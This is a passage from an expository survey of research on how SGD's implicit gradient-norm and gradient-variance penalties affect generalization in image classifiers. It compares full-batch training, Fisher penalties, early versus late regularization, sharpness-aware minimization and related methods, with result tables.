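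The penalty also can't distinguish between solutions that fit every example exactly. Every example's gradient is zero at such a solution, so the penalty is zero too, and $L$ and $\tilde L$ have the same global minima. The penalty can only influence which of these minima training moves toward, and only while the loss is still above zero.

### Adding the penalty explicitly

If this penalty explains why high learning rates help, adding it to the loss should produce the same benefit at a low learning rate. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small Wide-ResNet without batch normalization. They trained for 6,400 epochs with a batch size of 32 and replaced $\eta$ in the penalty with an adjustable strength $\lambda$.

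At a learning rate of $2^{-9}$ (about 0.002), the penalty clearly raised test accuracy late in training. The best penalty strength was $2^{-6}$ (about 0.016), which was also the best learning rate without a penalty. With the penalty, the same learning rate gave the highest training and test accuracy, whereas without it the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best for training accuracy.

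The agreement was looser for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the best penalty strength was eight times the best learning rate. On CIFAR-10, strong penalties also kept the network from reaching high training accuracy. Part of the effect could therefore come from fitting the training data less closely, a possibility the 2019 study tried to exclude by stopping training at a fixed loss.

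Another experiment separated the implicit penalty from the noise scale $\eta/B$ by taking $n$ short steps on each minibatch before drawing the next one. To a first approximation, this adds as much noise as a single step $n$ times as long, but the penalty is $n$ times weaker. With 400 epochs of training and the best learning rate for each $n$, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% for $n=1$ to 88.8% for $n=16$. So the amount of noise doesn't explain the benefit of SGD in this network.

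### Training without minibatch noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed minibatch noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step. They changed the training procedure until it matched SGD. One change was to add a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{4}$ times the mean squared gradient norm over fixed blocks of images. The gradient variance between blocks still depends on the weights, even though it no longer adds noise to the steps.

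| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| SGD with the penalty | 117,000 | 95.81% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many epochs and a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also clipping long gradients | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also the penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Also twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
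| Also blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping, neither of which is aimed at reducing gradient variance, closed about 18 points of the 20-point accuracy gap between full-batch training and SGD. The penalty and the changes made along with it closed the remaining two. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%, so the penalty may have helped partly by making a higher learning rate usable.

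The penalty did not significantly improve ordinary SGD, as one would expect if SGD already applies it. Injecting random noise into full-batch training did not close the gap. Additive noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

Without data augmentation, which is closer to the conditions of the 2019 study, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD after new tuning.

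### Which part of the penalty helps?

The squared norm of a minibatch gradient depends on both the full gradient and the variance, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) compared several penalties in large-batch training. They trained ResNet-18 networks with batches of 5,120 images, divided each batch into micro-batches of 128, and averaged a penalty over the micro-batches. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

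| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| Fisher penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| Average output-gradient penalty | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |
| Random output-gradient penalty | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

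The Fisher penalty is the squared norm of the micro-batch gradient with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Each example's gradient averages to zero over such labels, so if we ignore the way batch normalization links the examples, the expected penalty for a micro-batch of size $M$ is $\operatorname{tr}F/M$, with no contribution from the full gradient. Penalizing scatter alone was therefore enough to recover small-batch accuracy on three of the four datasets. But this scatter is the trace of the Fisher matrix, which for cross-entropy equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the penalty is equally a penalty on curvature.

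The two output-gradient penalties target how strongly the network's outputs respond to the weights, regardless of how wrong each prediction is. They brought little or no improvement on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made the network worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Novack and colleagues suggest that the loss gradient's weighting by the size and direction of the error may be essential.

The mean squared norm of a micro-batch gradient is about $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma/M$, so changing the micro-batch size $M$ should show whether variance matters more than the full gradient. Raising $M$ from 128 to 2,560 cuts the contribution of variance by a factor of 20. With this change, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the gradient norm penalty fell from 70.22% to 64.23%, below that of large-batch training with no penalty.

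That fits the idea that variance is the useful part, but the Fisher penalty results are hard to reconcile with it. Larger micro-batches weaken this penalty without changing what it measures, so a stronger coefficient should have made up for the difference, yet accuracy still dropped from 71.19% to 65.44%. One possible reason is that a batch of 5,120 contains 40 micro-batches of 128 but only two of 2,560, so the larger micro-batches give a much rougher estimate of the penalty.

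Reproducing the gradient norms of small-batch training isn't necessary for good accuracy either. Novack and colleagues also took steps in the direction of the large-batch gradient but with the length of a micro-batch gradient. This reached 92.16% on CIFAR-10, close to small-batch accuracy, although the gradient norms changed differently over training. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.4%, compared with 71.21% for small batches.

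### Early or late?

The 2019 measure uses the noise at the end of training, but Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* that the first few epochs matter. They recorded the trace of the Fisher matrix up to a fixed training loss, which the networks reached after two to seven epochs. Across learning rates, networks with a lower early trace ended with higher test accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the 2019 study, gradient variance after one epoch was a poor predictor of generalization, but the networks compared had different depths and different losses.

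They then trained networks with a learning rate 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, with and without penalties. The table shows test accuracy.

| Network and data | Best learning rate | Low rate | Low rate, gradient norm penalty | Low rate, Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 56.44% | 56.73% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 47.35% | 49.87% |
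| Simple convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 75.73% | 79.66% |

The Fisher penalty more than made up for the low learning rate in all three cases. Only the Tiny-ImageNet network was trained with data augmentation. With the best learning rate and standard augmentation, the penalty still helped in four of five settings, by 0.4 to 5.3 points.

To test whether timing matters, they switched on the Fisher penalty after a delay of 1 to 128 epochs. A short delay sometimes helped, but a late start gave significantly worse test accuracy and didn't close the gap to the best learning rate. If generalization depended on a low Fisher trace at the end of training, a late penalty should work about as well, provided it lowered the final trace as far. The comparison isn't perfect, because a late penalty has less time to act and they reused the strength that had worked best when the penalty was applied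 from the start.

A second experiment varied only the early phase of training. Two networks were trained for 20 epochs, one with strong regularization and one with weak. Each was then continued eight times with weak regularization and different random seeds. The runs that started from the network with the lower Fisher trace ended in flatter minima, as measured by the trace of the Hessian. Curvature at the end of training can therefore depend on what happened much earlier.

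Reducing gradient variance may improve generalization by slowing the memorization of wrong labels. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training images had randomized labels, the Fisher penalty raised the test accuracy of a VGG-11 from 41.74% to 60.18%. Mislabelled images had larger gradients than correctly labelled ones, and the penalty slowed learning on them more. This is consistent with cross-entropy loss, where a few badly fitted examples can supply most of the gradient variance.

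*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski et al., 2020) reports that networks that start training at a high learning rate have less gradient variance later on. Low final variance can therefore result from a large early learning rate, which may improve generalization in ways other than by reducing variance.

In the experiments by Novack and colleagues, networks that generalized poorly typically had a spike in micro-batch gradient norms early in training, after which the norms dropped far below those of small-batch training. Low norms late in training therefore accompanied worse generalization, the opposite of the 2019 pattern. However, the networks stopped training at different losses, and gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the low late norms may only reflect a closer fit to the training data.

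### Methods that target the variance

Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that how much gradients vary between minibatches estimates how much the solution would change with a different training sample. They built loss functions of two variables in which a misleading minimum was deeper and broader than the one that generalized better. SGD still settled at the better minimum, where the gradient variance was smaller. Its average test loss was 5.3, compared with at least 11 for full-batch gradient descent, with or without random noise. Flatness would have predicted the wrong minimum here, but they designed the example by hand.

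They also added two penalties to the loss, one on the gradient variance per example and one on the distance between the current example's gradient and the full gradient. In a sparse regression problem with 40 training examples, most combinations had a lower test loss than SGD. The best test loss was 14% lower with both penalties than with the variance penalty alone.

For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, they used only the second penalty and dropped the full gradient from it to save computation. This left the squared norm of a minibatch gradient, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance. Small penalties consistently lowered the test loss, but large ones could raise it at higher learning rates. Training took about 2.2 times as long as with plain SGD.

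Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also penalizes gradient variance, although its purpose is to find flat minima. It computes each gradient at weights that it has first moved a short way uphill. In a simplified version, the move is $\rho\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the gradient of a micro-batch of size $M$. To first order, the gradient there is $\hat g + \rho\hat H\hat g$, which is the gradient of the micro-batch loss plus $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$. Averaged over micro-batches, the penalty is about

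$$\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{M}\right)$$

Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, use this to explain why SAM works better with smaller micro-batches. Cutting the micro-batch size $M$ from 128 to 16 makes the variance penalty eight times as strong. If SAM computes the uphill step from all the training data, the variance term disappears, and SAM then offers little or no gain over ordinary training. They argue that the variance term helps because it approximates the Hessian's trace near a minimum, but this approximation can fail badly under cross-entropy.

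*Beyond Sharpness* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to use gradient noise as a training target. They call the trace of the minibatch gradient covariance "nonuniformity" and argue that it affects generalization separately from sharpness. For vision transformers on a small set of photographs, test error rose with nonuniformity but was only loosely related to sharpness. However, the plots follow networks during training, and both test error and gradient noise can change simply because training progresses.

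Their method needs three gradients per step:

1. Compute the minibatch gradient at the current weights.
2. Compute it again a short way uphill, as SAM does. The difference between the two gradients approximates the direction in which the minibatch gradient norm grows fastest.
3. Subtract a running average of past differences, which stands in for the full-data value. Move the weights along the remainder, compute a third gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

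The method therefore penalizes the rise in loss along a direction in which gradient variance should grow, instead of the variance itself.

The variance-reduction method beat both SAM and an adaptive version of SAM in 12 of 13 comparisons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.06 to 0.56 percentage points. In the other comparison, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, it was 0.13 points behind adaptive SAM. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, it reached 93.48% accuracy, compared with 92.45% for SAM. The gains are small but fairly consistent. However, the main results don't include an ablation that keeps the third gradient and removes the variance direction, so the gains could come from the extra computation or the second move instead.

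### Penalties that fail

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, also found that a gradient norm penalty can worsen vision transformers when training uses an adaptive optimizer and raises the learning rate gradually at the start. The penalty destabilizes the running gradient statistics on which such optimizers rely. Phasing it in slowly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3% over a constant penalty. Two thirds of the settings in the 2019 study used adaptive optimizers, so the SGD results above may not carry over to them. Researchers are still extending gradient norm penalties to other optimizers, and *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) adds them to a method that rescales steps by the Fisher matrix.

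Estimating the full gradient more accurately at the same weights makes the steps less noisy but leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, so it differs from finding weights where the examples' gradients agree. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) improves the estimate with a technique from survey statistics. Overall, this improved training stability, speed and generalization, most clearly with optimizers such as Adam and less with plain SGD. But the paper concludes that variance reduction alone doesn't fully explain generalization, and that some randomness is useful.

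In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) show that penalizing a proxy for sharpness can easily miss SAM's full benefit. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Penalties on the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue generally improved on SGD but stayed well below SAM, although they were applied only to the final layer. Replacing SAM's uphill direction with a random one of the same length lowered validation accuracy late in training from 80.5% to 76.5%, about the same as SGD.

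Ordinary training with random perturbations of a suitable size at every step reached a test accuracy of 80.1%. But the training accuracy of those networks was only 95.7%, compared with almost 100% for SAM. Two methods can therefore have nearly the same test accuracy but very different generalization gaps.
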